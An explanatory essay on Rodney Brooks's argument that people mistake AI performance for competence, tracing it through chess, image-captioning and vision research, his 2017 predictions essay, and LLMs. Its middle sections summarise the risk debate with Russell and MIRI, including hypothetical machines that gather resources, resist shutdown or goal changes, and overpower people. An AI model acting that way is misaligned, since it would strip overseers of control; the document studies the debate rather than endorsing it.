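# Rodney Brooks on mistaking AI performance for competence, 2015 to 2026

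## The 2015 essay and its two examples

*Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise And Danger* (2015), a short essay by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, argues that when people see a machine do one task well, they mistakenly credit it with the wider abilities a person would need for that task. As a result, they expect too much of artificial intelligence (AI), whether they are hopeful or fearful about it. Brooks has since restated and extended the argument, most recently in 2026.

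Brooks joined the faculty of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1984 and ran its AI laboratory from 1997 to 2007, according to MIT CSAIL's *Rodney Brooks* page. He was also a founder of iRobot, which makes the Roomba floor cleaner, and of Rethink Robotics, which built a factory robot called Baxter. He wrote the essay for Edge, a website that put one question a year to a large group of scientists and writers. The 2015 question was "What do you think about machines that think?", and nearly 200 people answered it, according to *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of AI smarter than people. AI risk was in the news, and the prompt mentioned the philosopher Nick Bostrom on superintelligence and the astronomer Martin Rees on humanity's "final hour", and quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking's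 recent warning that full AI could end the human race.

Brooks had already responded to the alarm in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), published on Robohub on 11 November, which told readers to relax. He wrote that the real progress of the time was in deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. Such a network could tell pictures of cats from other pictures, but it lacked the understanding that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders, the ability to explain its verdicts, and any desires. A malevolent machine would need all three, plus a good understanding of people. Brooks gave his own Roomba as an example. It finds its way around rearranged furniture and circles over a dirty patch until the patch is clean, but it has no idea that houses or humans exist.

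That post explains what machines lacked. The Edge essay adds an explanation of why onlookers don't notice the lack, and a pair of terms. Brooks uses *performance* to mean how well a system does one task that people have watched it do. *Competence* is the wider set of related abilities that anyone would expect of a person who did that task. He also borrows the term *suitcase word* from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky for a word, such as "think" or "learn", that has many different meanings.

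### The argument in steps

Laid out in order, the reasoning runs like this:

1. "Think" and "intelligence" are suitcase words. Each covers many mechanisms and many levels of understanding.
2. People therefore use the same word for a machine's performance on one task and for the general competence of a human being.
3. In humans the two go together. Someone who can caption a photograph of a baby can also point to the baby.
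4. In machines they come apart, as chess programs and image-labelling systems show.
5. So people who reason from a machine's performance to a human sort of competence grossly overestimate what machines can do now and "in the next few decades".
6. Fears that AI will conquer people or make them irrelevant rest on that reasoning, and so they are "not even remotely well grounded".

Brooks leaves the third step mostly unstated, though both of his examples depend on it, and he returned to it at length in 2017. He closes by comparing the leap from today's AI to runaway AI with seeing more efficient combustion engines come on the market and concluding that warp drives, the faster-than-light engines of science fiction, will arrive soon. The engines really are better, but continuing to improve them in that way would never produce a warp drive.

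### Chess

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Brooks writes that by 2015 dozens of chess programs that ran on laptops had higher ratings than any human had ever reached, but that none was close to human competence at the game.

His reason lies in how the programs worked. They used brute-force tree search with a heuristic evaluation. Such a program lists every legal move in the current position, then every reply to each move, then every answer to each reply, and so on, forming a branching tree. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, two moves by each side already produce some 810,000 lines of play. Where the program stops looking ahead, a formula scores the position, mostly by counting pieces and judging their placement. The program then works back up the tree, assuming that each side always picks its best move, and plays the move with the best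 guaranteed score. Once computers were fast enough, in the 1970s, this method beat programs that tried to copy how people say they think about a move.

The only reason a program like this can give for a move is that it leads to a part of the tree where the opponent's options are worse. A human coach can explain why a certain type of move is good, and the pupil can then use it in positions neither of them has seen. The brute-force program can only act as a sparring partner, and the pupil has to draw all the lessons. Brooks adds that the program doesn't know that it is playing something called chess, or what playing is.

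Those complaints differ in kind. General ideas about good moves are part of being good at chess, and a better chess machine might acquire them. But knowing what a game is belongs to a person's general understanding of life, and a machine would not obviously gain that by playing better chess.

There is now some evidence about general ideas in chess programs. The claim that all chess programs use brute force stopped being true within three years, when Google's AI laboratory DeepMind built AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. A neural network guides its search toward promising moves. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could detect many human chess concepts in that network, although it was trained without human games.

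Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for ideas that humans did *not* have. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal space. For a given position they took the line of play AlphaZero chose and compared it with lines it considered and rejected. They then searched for a vector v that satisfied

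minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's internal activations t moves along the chosen and the rejected line. Put simply, v has to be more present in the plan AlphaZero liked, and minimising the sum of its absolute entries keeps it simple. Most of the vectors this produced were no use. The team tried to teach each one to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero by training it on example positions, and this filter removed 97.6% of them. A further filter threw out 27.1% of the remainder because they did not look specific to AlphaZero's games as against human ones.

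Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world titles, then took part in a human test. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, an article on the chess site Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first attempted a set of puzzles built on three or four of the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. All four improved, with scores going from 0 to 5 out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Their pooled score rose from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. Four people is a very small sample, and the practice may simply have primed them to look for strange moves.

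Brooks's remark that programs have no general ideas was about brute-force chess programs. AlphaZero works differently, and it does seem to contain ideas that carry over from one position to the next, including some that world champions found new. His claim about teaching, that the inferences would be up to the human, holds up better. AlphaZero didn't explain its concepts. Researchers had to extract them with a method that gives no written description, and the grandmasters had to work out the point of each puzzle by looking at moves.

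A different chess network illustrates Brooks's point more clearly than his own example did. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a model that plays at grandmaster level, with a rating of about 2750, without tree search. In Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting places of the pieces behind the pawns, its play drops closer to amateur level. A human grandmaster loses the benefit of memorised openings in that variant but keeps most of their other skill. The network's early layers encode human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but the figure falls to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which drive its strong play.

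### The baby and the stuffed toy

The second example was closer to what people were excited about at the time. A deep learning system had labelled a photograph, in English, as a baby with a stuffed toy. Brooks grants that this was far better than AI researchers would have predicted five years earlier.

Brooks does not name the system he has in mind, but *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014) describes one of that kind, built at Google. One neural network turns the whole picture into a single list of numbers. A second network receives that list once, at the start, and produces a sentence word by word, each time giving every word in its vocabulary a probability that depends on the picture and the words so far. Training raises the probability of captions that people wrote. On one standard set of images, the system scored 59 on a measure that counts how many of a caption's words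 also appear in human captions. The previous best was 25, and people score about 69. A reader of these scores could easily think that machines could almost see.

Brooks lists what was missing:

- The system does not know where the baby is. At best, he says, such an algorithm can give each pixel a probability of being baby, and it cannot rule out that pixels at opposite edges of the picture both belong to the same one.
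- It does not know how a baby is put together. It may have learned to detect an eye-like patch and a foot-like patch, with nothing about how eyes and feet can lie in relation to each other.
- So a grotesque collage of baby parts could fool it into answering "baby". A person would see at once that it was a collage.
- It is useless for telling a robot where to reach to pick the baby up, feed it or change it.

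The first point was already out of date as a statement about deep learning in general. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013) had presented R-CNN, a deep network that picks out candidate regions of an image and classifies each one. It scored 31.4% on a standard detection contest, against 24.3% for the best earlier method, so it was far from reliable but did locate objects. In December 2014, a month before Brooks's essay, *Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions* (2014) described a captioning project that ran R-CNN first and represented each picture by its 19 best boxes together with the whole image. Brooks was right about captioners like Google's, which produce a sentence but no locations. He also mentions that work was under way to add "focus of attention", and *Show, Attend and Tell* (2015), on captioning with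 visual attention, came out that February.

The collage test has held up much better. Researchers have since run several versions of it, apparently without having Brooks in mind. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* describes early results in which networks shown a teapot with the texture of a golf ball classified it by the texture, and seemed to use local bits of outline without access to the overall shape. In 2022 Nicholas Baker and James Elder tried figures they called Frankensteins, according to YFile, the news site of York University in Canada. They cut animal silhouettes across the middle, flipped the lower half and rejoined the pieces. These figures confuse people but did not confuse the networks, according to eeDesignIt's *Brightest AI Models Don’t Match Human Visual Processing*. A system that saw whole bodies would be confused by them too.

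Some newer networks do better at recognising whole shapes. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) points out that flipping half a silhouette does not change a symmetrical shape, and that black outlines hide fine differences. Its own test uses pairs of pictures made from the same sixteen square patches, arranged, for example, as a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A model scores only if it identifies both pictures, so recognising the patches doesn't help. With nine animals to choose from, guessing would succeed about once in 81 tries. Scores for the 86 models tested ranged from almost zero to near human level. ResNet-50, a standard network of the mid-2010s, scored 16.67%. Two other models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, 76.35% and 74.96%, but on the anagrams the first scored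 23.61% and the second, which was trained to match images with text, scored 77.78%.

This is strong evidence for Brooks's point that performance on the usual benchmark is a poor measure of competence. But the second model did have much of the competence, which came from a different way of training. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) provides similar evidence of competence, as most of the recent models it examined can use shape to tell an object from its background.

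A system can recognise a wolf from its overall shape without noticing that something is wrong with it. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest current equivalent of Brooks's collage, a set of 554 doctored images, each paired with a normal version. The task is to count parts, such as the ears on a four-eared rabbit or the heads on a five-headed giraffe. People answered correctly for 98.9% of the normal pictures and 97.5% of the doctored ones. Sixteen models that take both images and text averaged 91.6% and 49.5%. In 77% of their mistakes, the models gave the number the animal would normally have. Removing a part fooled them much more often than adding one.

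When Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted, the models scored 4.3 percentage points higher. Recognising the rabbit seems to be part of the trouble, because the model then relies too much on how many ears rabbits usually have and too little on the ears in the picture. Warning the models that some images were altered raised the average only to 53.8%, and letting four of them reason before answering added about four points. The main runs had reasoning switched off, and the set does not include the strongest models of late 2026, so these results are not the best that AI can do. They still look better than those from a year earlier. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports that five leading models of the time scored 2.12% when counting the legs of three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. The pictures and the form of the questions differ, so the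 size of the improvement is hard to judge.

The tendency also appears outside counting. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) removed an expected part from a familiar object and found that ten models often reported the part as visible, sometimes even when a separate tool's output indicated that it was missing. Their diagnostic set is small, and they say larger studies are needed to establish how common the error is.

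### The missing premise

If Brooks is right about everything he says of the machines of 2015, then performance does not guarantee competence, and inferring one from the other was a bad argument. But that does not show that competence was decades away. Steps 1 to 4 of his argument contain no dates, so to reach "the next few decades" in step 5, he needs a further premise, that the missing abilities will be slow to come.

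Brooks never argues for his forecast about what machines will not do, and he comes close to denying that anyone could. He writes that "we really have no idea how hard it will be" to give deep learning attention and a sense of spatial structure, how long it will take, or whether the whole approach will hit a dead end. He then describes the history of backpropagation, the learning method behind deep learning, which took thirty years to succeed. Along the way, many researchers were wrongly sure it had no future. Brooks means this as a caution, since they might just as well have been right, but it is an odd story to tell in support of a confident forecast.

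Brooks's warp drive comparison stands in for an argument that competence will come slowly. Nobody knows how to build a warp drive, or whether physics allows one, so a better car engine is no progress toward it. If better performance were likewise no progress toward competence, Brooks could safely assume that competence will come slowly. Whether the two are so unrelated is disputed, and the essay's two examples are mixed evidence. Brooks treated holistic shape perception as a hard research problem of unknown length, yet some models largely had it ten years later. A year after that, models still miscounted a rabbit's ears.

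The tension is plainer in the 2014 post. Brooks says there that a successful malevolent AI will take "most likely, centuries", and that with spectacular luck the next thirty years might bring AI with the intentions of a lizard. But he also calls the time scale "a completely open question", citing a study of 95 predictions of human-level AI in which experts did no better than anyone else. He concludes that people just guess, which would apply to his own prediction of centuries as well.

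"Not well grounded" is strictly a comment on evidence, so Brooks may be making only the more modest claim that chess programs and photo captions were no reason to expect runaway AI soon. The examples support that claim, which doesn't depend on a timetable. But the claim gives no reason to think that runaway AI is far off, and it leaves open whether a machine would need anything like human competence to do great harm, a question his critics pressed him on in 2017.

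## 2017: why people over-generalize, and the dispute over danger

The 2015 essay describes a confusion between performance and competence but doesn't explain why sensible people fall into it. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, Brooks (2017) attributes the confusion to people judging machines by a method that works well on other people. He published it as a long blog post in September 2017, and *MIT Technology Review* ran an edited version in October. The post also makes a much fuller case against the idea that AI could be dangerous. Some of the people he was arguing with had already answered him, and one replied to him by name in 2019.

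### From one task to the next

Everyone learns to judge other people's abilities from small samples. If a stranger in a foreign city gives clear directions in a visitor's language, it is probably worth asking the same stranger how to pay on the bus. Someone who drives a manual car can almost certainly drive an automatic, although a North American who drives an automatic may not be able to drive a manual. In another of Brooks's examples, an employee in a large hardware store sends a customer looking for an electrical fitting to the garden tools. The customer will then ask somebody else about a bathroom fixture, because the wrong answer suggests that this employee doesn't know the store's layout.

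Brooks then gives the example of a photograph of people playing Frisbee in a park. Anyone who can say what the picture shows can also say what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far a person can throw one, whether a person can eat one, and whether a three-month-old can play. The image-labelling systems of 2017 could produce the same label but could not answer those questions, because all they did was label pictures. People who judged such a system as they would judge a person assumed from the label that it also knew about parks, ages and weather.

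Brooks gives no formula, but his mechanism fits into one. Call the task that somebody has watched A, and some other task B. The observer uses

P(B | A, person), the chance that a person who does A can also do B,

but needs

P(B | A, machine), the chance that a machine that does A can also do B.

The gap between the two is the size of the mistake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 98% of adults who can label the Frisbee picture also know whether a Frisbee is edible, but only 2% of labelling systems can answer that question. An observer who expects a system to do as well as a person overestimates its chance of answering by 96 percentage points. Brooks lists six questions about the picture. If the same figures held for all of them, the observer would expect 5.9 right answers and the average system would give 0.1. The observer may be right about people and about the label, but is wrong to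 apply the rate for people to machines.

The same mistake can make people underrate a machine. Suppose the hardware store replaces its employee with a touch-screen directory. An employee who gets one location wrong might have a 30% chance of getting the next one right, while a directory with a single bad entry might have a 99% chance (these numbers are also invented). A customer who gives up on the screen after one wrong answer has underestimated it by 69 percentage points. In general, when a machine fails at something people find easy, an observer will expect it to fail at everything harder, because a person would.

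Brooks's own example starts from a failure, yet he concludes only that people overrate AI. Generalizing from performance to competence could also lead people to underrate it, depending on which performances they hear about. Brooks does give a reason to think they hear mostly about successes. Researchers, and especially their press offices, like to describe a narrow result with a word such as "learn" or "reason", and the qualifications are lost by the time the story becomes a headline. That is plausible, but he doesn't count successes and failures in the news or measure people's habit of generalizing, which experiments tested only later.

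One reader of the post objected that toddlers learn to say "Frisbee" and "park" without any grasp of distance, ages or weather. Brooks answered that he meant adults. So the inference isn't safe for all people, though it is safe for the sort of adult the observer has met thousands of times. Nobody has that much experience of a new kind of machine, and a figure that was right for the labelling systems of 2017 may be wrong for their successors.

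### Seven errors and four futures

Brooks sorts predictions about AI into four scenarios. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) would mean autonomous agents that operate much as living beings do. He thinks this is possible in principle but much further off than most pundits think. The *Singularity* is the idea that AI will become better than people at AI research and then improve itself beyond what people can predict. In the *misaligned values* scenario, machines become superhuman at getting things done but do not share human values. In the *hostile machines* scenario, they dislike people and decide to destroy them.

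He then marks each of seven errors with the scenarios where he thinks it does the most damage.

| Error | What goes wrong | Scenarios Brooks marks |
|---|---|---|
| Over- and underestimating | People expect too much of a technology in the short run and too little in the long run. | All four |
| Imagining magic | People know no limits for a technology far beyond their own, so they can claim anything for it and nobody can refute them. | Singularity, misaligned values, hostile machines |
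| Performance versus competence | People expect of a machine what they would expect of a person who did the same task. | AGI, Singularity, misaligned values |
| Suitcase words | People hear that a machine "learns" or "plays" and assume that it does so as a human would. | AGI, Singularity |
| Exponentials | People assume that AI will keep improving by the same multiple, though nothing guarantees it. | AGI and, above all, the Singularity |
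| Hollywood scenarios | People imagine one new machine arriving in a world that is otherwise unchanged. | Misaligned values, hostile machines |
| Speed of deployment | People expect AI to spread as fast as a website update, though factories and vehicles last for decades. | Singularity, misaligned values, hostile machines |

Brooks's best illustration of the exponential error comes from his fundraising at MIT. The storage in a $400 iPod doubled every year from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007, and he used to ask sponsors what people would do with all that storage if the doubling continued. Ten more doublings would have given about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017. The best iPod on sale that year had 128, because demand for more storage had stopped once people could carry a music library in a pocket.

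In 2017, Brooks marked where each error does most harm, and he did not mark performance versus competence for hostile machines. In his 2015 essay, he had used that idea to argue against the fear of AI systems "conquering humans". The missing mark doesn't withdraw the older claim. Brooks doesn't explain the difference, but it makes sense, because seeing a program win at chess may lead someone to overrate its intelligence but gives no hint that it hates anybody. His 2017 case against hostile machines relies on other errors, chiefly the Hollywood one.

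### Brooks's case against danger

Brooks accepts that AI can have misaligned values in a weak sense. For example, someone who has just bought an airline ticket sees advertisements for flights to the same city on every page, because the advertising algorithm's designers chose a poor measure of success. He calls this dumb and doesn't see it as a sign of a super-capable machine.

He rejects the strong version, and he quotes one of its proponents without a name, "as an act of generosity". The words come from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, who had answered the same 2015 Edge question as Brooks. Russell describes a machine whose only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. It might invent incredible technologies while converting all the matter it could reach into paper clips, and its decisions would still be "just plain dumb". Brooks replies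 that no version of the real world would ever contain such a program, and that it is the prediction that is plain dumb. His reasoning is short:

1. To subvert human society, a program would need a very good understanding of people.
2. A program with that understanding would also understand the problems it was causing them.
3. So there could not be a program smart enough to subvert society that failed to understand the harm.

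Even if every step of Brooks's argument is right, it follows only that the machine would know about the harm. To conclude that the machine would be safe, he must also assume that a machine that knew would stop, or that its makers would have ensured that it did, and he doesn't argue for either assumption.

Brooks argues that people would see hostile machines coming. Arrogant machines would appear first, then annoying ones, then grumpy ones. Machines somewhat less intelligent and less belligerent than a superintelligence that wanted to be rid of humanity would follow, still long before the superintelligence itself. People would adapt both the machines and the world along the way, so there might be challenges but no sudden shock.

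Brooks also argued that an AI system could not simply commandeer a factory to make more paper clips. Factories run on programmable logic controllers, a device introduced in 1968 to replace electrical relays. Changing how information flows between them takes weeks of work by consultants and then by people who rewire the hardware, and one large manufacturer told Brooks that it aimed for three software upgrades every twenty years. People would therefore be in the loop "worrying about physical wiring for decades to come". Russell had called for AI that is provably aligned with human values. Brooks thinks such proofs are a vain hope, because large teams cannot prove even that a 1,000-line program is safe from hackers. But he doesn't think people need them, since they lived for thousands of years with horses, which have superhuman strength and desires of their own, without proving any theorems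 about them.

### What the critics were claiming

The dispute was by then three years old. In January 2015, Rob Bensinger replied in MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* to Brooks's November 2014 post on Robohub, which told readers to relax, and to a review by the philosopher John Searle. Bensinger does not discuss the Edge essay, but his objections are still relevant to it and to the 2017 post, because Brooks kept the positions Bensinger criticized.

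Bensinger answers that Bostrom's worry did not come from overrating recent progress in AI, as Brooks supposed. Bostrom ran an Oxford institute that studied technology over centuries, and he would have kept caring about AGI even if he had learned that it was fifty or more years away. "Nobody's asking whether a conspiracy of roombas and chatterbots could take over the world", Bensinger writes. This seriously limits the over-generalization argument, which may explain why a newspaper reader in 2014 found AI frightening but cannot refute a case for danger that was never based on what a particular machine had been seen to do.

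Bensinger also says Bostrom was not thinking of the malevolent machine in Brooks's post. Bensinger argues that programmers keep making AI better at planning and at scientific prediction because both are useful, and that a good enough planner may then treat people as resources or competition without any feelings about them. He asks readers to imagine being trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue steers a robotic knight that can crush them. They would care which outcomes it brings about and how good it is at doing so, not whether it counts as a chess player. Bensinger was replying to Searle, but the example also works as a reply to Brooks's complaint in the Edge essay that a chess program doesn't know what playing is.

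MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) explains why indifference could be enough to make a machine dangerous. The conversation began with *The Myth Of AI* (2014), in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier called fear of AI a kind of religion, and both Brooks and Russell commented on it. According to MIRI, nearly any goal gives a capable machine the same intermediate aims of gaining resources, improving its abilities, and preventing anyone from changing its goal, because each helps it achieve that goal. A machine whose only goal is to compute more digits of pi would do best by turning everything available into computers and removing anyone who might interfere.

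Brooks and his critics agree that hostile machines are a fantasy, but they disagree about misaligned values. The 2017 blog post distinguishes hostility from misaligned values, while the edited version blurs them by referring to AI "that has values different from ours and might try to destroy us", a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017).

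Bensinger compares a dangerous AGI to Deep Blue "but with expertise over arbitrary physical configurations". Chess has fixed rules, a short list of legal moves and a board that both sides can see in full, and the physical world has none of these. Bensinger concedes that such a machine would need a different design and would have to learn the rules of each environment. Brooks could fairly call the step from chess to the physical world an inference from performance to competence, or an appeal to magic. To overpower people, even a machine without malice would need the understanding of them that Brooks called for in his 2014 post. It would also need a direct understanding of the world and hands or tools that could outdo theirs. But these requirements affect how hard such a machine would be to build, not what it would do once built.

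### Understanding a goal and sharing it

In a comment in the Edge discussion, quoted in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk*, Russell locates the danger in "the ability to make high-quality decisions". Quality here means how well a decision serves the goal the designer specified, and the designer may have specified it wrongly. Russell argues that if a system chooses values for n variables but its goal depends on only k of them, where k is smaller than n, it will often push the others to extremes. People may care about one of those other variables.

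A small invented case shows why. A machine divides 100 litres of water between a factory, which gets x, and a town, which gets y. Its goal counts only the factory's output, which rises with x. It therefore has to

maximise x subject to x + y ≤ 100, with x and y not below zero,

and the answer is x = 100 and y = 0. Now give the machine a perfect model of thirst, so that it can predict exactly what the town will suffer. The answer does not change, because y still appears nowhere in the goal.

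Russell argued in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (October 2019) that Brooks's argument goes wrong at this point. The article, which comes from a chapter of his book *Human Compatible*, quotes Brooks's sentence about subverting society as the most explicit attack on the *orthogonality thesis*. That is Bostrom's name for the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A self-driving car that becomes a better driver, for example, does not start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17. Russell accepts that a machine clever enough to subvert society may well be aware of the problems it causes. But if its best plan causes them, its goal must have left out something people value, so the problems are "none of its concern".

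This seems right, and it is awkward for Brooks. People who know they are hurting somebody are usually moved to stop, and his argument works only if the same is true of machines. But his post warns against assuming that a machine with one human ability also has the others that usually accompany it in people.

Brooks's defenders can still argue that nobody would build such a machine. Russell shows that it is possible, and that it would behave badly if its makers gave it a fixed and incomplete goal, but he doesn't show that engineers would keep giving machines such goals as the machines grew more capable. His Edge answer gives reasons for hope. Machines could learn what people value by watching them, there is plenty of data about human behaviour, companies have strong economic reasons to solve the problem, and it does not look intrinsically harder than learning how the rest of the world works.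 A domestic robot that watched its owner make coffee every morning could learn to help without making it a goal to get coffee for itself. On this view, a machine's understanding of people is useful for safety, much as Brooks assumed, but only if somebody designs the machine to act on it. Russell thought that would take research, while Brooks seems to have expected it to come with ordinary engineering.

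### Warnings and timing

Brooks expected grumpy and belligerent machines to appear before more dangerous ones, but an indifferent planner may not show any bad temper. Milder forms of misalignment could still come first, and by Russell's account they already had. He says that social-media algorithms had learned to increase clicks by manipulating people's preferences, with disastrous consequences for democracy. This example, which involves no factory wiring, supports Brooks's prediction that lesser troubles will precede greater ones. It gives less support to his assumption that people will fix them in time.

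The warnings would also have to last long enough to be useful. Bostrom expected superintelligence to follow soon after the first AGI, because AI would take over more of the work of improving AI. Brooks would call that exponentialism, so the two sides disagree here more about the pace of research than about safety. Russell adds that a machine pursuing a goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since it would then fail. If so, people could not count on correcting a very capable machine after the warning. Horses are a poor comparison here because they are stronger than people but cannot out-plan them. In reply to a different objection, Russell mentions chimpanzees, which probably have better short-term memory than humans but survive only because humans allow it.

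The disagreement about timing was narrower than it looked, because neither Bostrom's nor Russell's argument about danger required AGI to be close. Bensinger cites a 2013 survey of much-cited AI researchers, whose median answers gave a 10% chance by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070 that AI could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Bostrom thought these answers put too little weight on later dates. In his review *Russell's Human Compatible*, the economist Robin Hanson quotes Russell's book as giving a timeline of about eighty years.

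They rejected the step from "nobody knows when" to "relax". Kaj Sotala, who co-wrote the study of predictions that Brooks had cited in 2014, told him in a comment that it supported low confidence in both directions. Bensinger compares Brooks with someone in 1850 who looks at the long history of failed flying machines. That person could reasonably doubt that one would fly within sixty years, but had no good reason to be confident that flight was centuries away. Russell points out that in 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than twenty-four hours after Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of extracting atomic energy.

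Preparation takes time too. Bensinger says it would be little comfort to learn that AGI was 200 years away if safe AGI was 250 years away. Russell imagines astronomers in 2019 finding a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, when nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to start work.

Brooks can reply that astronomers would have measured the asteroid's path. When a reader of the 2017 post said that similar arguments could dismiss global warming, he answered that there had long been data for warming but "no evidence at all" that superintelligent machines were possible. He added that people can imagine many horrible futures, and that taking each one seriously would leave them frozen by fear. This is his best argument on timing, but it fits poorly with his statement in the same post that AGI is of course possible in principle. If a machine can match a human mind, it would be surprising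 if none could exceed it.

The argument's force depends on what the critics were asking for. Hanson reads Russell as wanting only a few people to look into the problem, which is a modest precaution against something possible but unproven. MIRI went further, arguing in 2014 that some of the most talented people working on climate change would do more good on AGI safety. Brooks's contrast between measured warming and imagined machines is much harder to dismiss when applied to that proposal.

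## 2023 to 2025: language models and experiments on human judgment

The machines Brooks wrote about in 2015 and 2017 each did one job. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, would give a plausible answer to a question about almost anything, including who can play Frisbee. It runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network whose training begins with predicting text. Between 2023 and 2025, Brooks extended his argument to LLMs and changed his claim about machines. In the same years, economists and computer scientists began to measure how people judge AI, which Brooks had only described.

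### Fluent answers and strange failures

OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model, in March 2023. Later that month, Brooks repeated his advice to calm down in *What Will Transformers Transform?* Many people had concluded from ChatGPT's fluency that AGI was close, which he called a clear case of mistaking performance for competence. He compared two witty replies from ChatGPT with several failures. In one failure, taken from the economist Gary Smith, a user wrote that a table didn't fit in a car "because it was too small" and asked what was too small. ChatGPT answered that the table was, then agreed that a smaller car could help. Brooks argued that nobody who could write the witty replies would be that bad at reasoning about space and numbers.

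He explains this by how an LLM produces text. It takes the words so far, estimates which words are likely to come next, picks one with some randomness, and repeats. Brooks concludes that it has nothing but correlations between words, and that it "cannot reason, and it has no model of the world". He had also tried ChatGPT himself while moving a program he had worked on for more than thirty years to an Apple computer with the new M1 chip, where his old method for one step no longer worked. ChatGPT gave him a fluent explanation that mentioned the M1 at the start but then described his old method, which was correct for the previous chip but not for the M1.

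Brooks also asks whether he is wrong. He lists more than twenty technologies since the 1960s that people took as a sign of imminent human-level AI, and says it was right to discount the hype each time. But he wonders whether he is "just pattern matching" and has become a grumpy old man. This is a fair worry, because past disappointments are a good reason to start out sceptical of the next technology but give little information about how it differs from the earlier ones.

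The subtitle of Brooks's interview with Glenn Zorpette in *IEEE Spectrum* that May told readers to stop confusing performance with competence, according to the blog post *Rodney Brooks Talks about AI* (2023). Futurism quotes Brooks as saying in the interview that LLMs are good at "saying what an answer should sound like", which is different from what it should be. He admitted that LLMs had surprised him a little, but their success barely changed his opinion of machines. It lowered his opinion of how much thought goes into talking. In a passage quoted in KOAA's *Researcher Rodney Brooks says current AI intelligence is overrated*, he concluded that much of human language is rote.

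### The Three Laws

In July 2024 Brooks, in *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, reduced his view to three rules:

1. People who see an AI system do a task immediately estimate its competence in related areas, and the estimate is usually far too high.
2. Most successful AI systems have a person somewhere in the loop, whose intelligence makes up for the system's failings.
3. Unless its makers carefully box in where and how a system is used, it will meet a long tail of special cases that take decades to find and fix, and each fix is "AI-complete".

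The person in the second law may be the user, who picks the useful result from a page of search results or lifts a stuck Roomba off the carpet. It may also be someone the company keeps out of sight. According to Brooks, remote staff helped the driverless cars in San Francisco every couple of minutes. A large online retailer ran shops where customers could simply walk out with their purchases, while workers in India spent an hour or more per customer watching video to see what they had taken. Hidden helpers make the error in the first law worse, because onlookers credit the software with decisions that a person made.

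The third law is about open worlds such as roads. In an invented example, if a million kinds of odd event can happen on the road and each occurs once in a hundred million trips, about one trip in a hundred will include one of them, and engineers who have prepared a car for a thousand kinds have removed only a thousandth of the problem. In reality some kinds are more common than others, so the early fixes help more and progress looks fast at first. Human drivers deal with a tumbleweed or a flying sheet of styrofoam by using general knowledge that has little to do with driving, which is why Brooks calls the fixes AI-complete. He told a reader that the term roughly means that a fix would take a complete AI system, more powerful than the one under repair. Chess has no such long list of rare events, so faster computers were enough to win.

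Brooks himself says that a system with general capabilities would not need training on every odd event. His third law therefore applies to LLMs only if they lack such capabilities, which is the point in dispute.

### Language and human shape as promises

In *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* (May 2025), Brooks explains why these two technologies in particular mislead people. He had earlier proposed a law that people treat a robot's appearance as a promise about what it can do. A robot with arms, legs and a head looks as if it could do any manual job. Similarly, an LLM sounds as if it could do any office job, because people who are good with words can usually reason and tell true statements from false ones. Brooks compares this to a fast talker's con.

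Brooks's case against humanoid robots depends more on physics and logistics than on psychology. Engineers made computing cheap by halving the current in a circuit about 22 times, a roughly four-million-fold reduction, and the circuit still registered a one or a zero. But a machine that has to lift a real load might shrink to a quarter of its size at best. Deployment is also slow. Brooks first rode in a self-driving Waymo car on a freeway in 2012, and thirteen years later he could take one only in limited areas of a few US cities.

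In 2017 Brooks could say that AI was narrow because an image labeller did nothing except label images. LLMs could do many kinds of task, so his criticism shifted to how they work. He wrote in the 2024 post that they "cannot reason at all", and in 2025 that they have "only the ability to predict likely next words".

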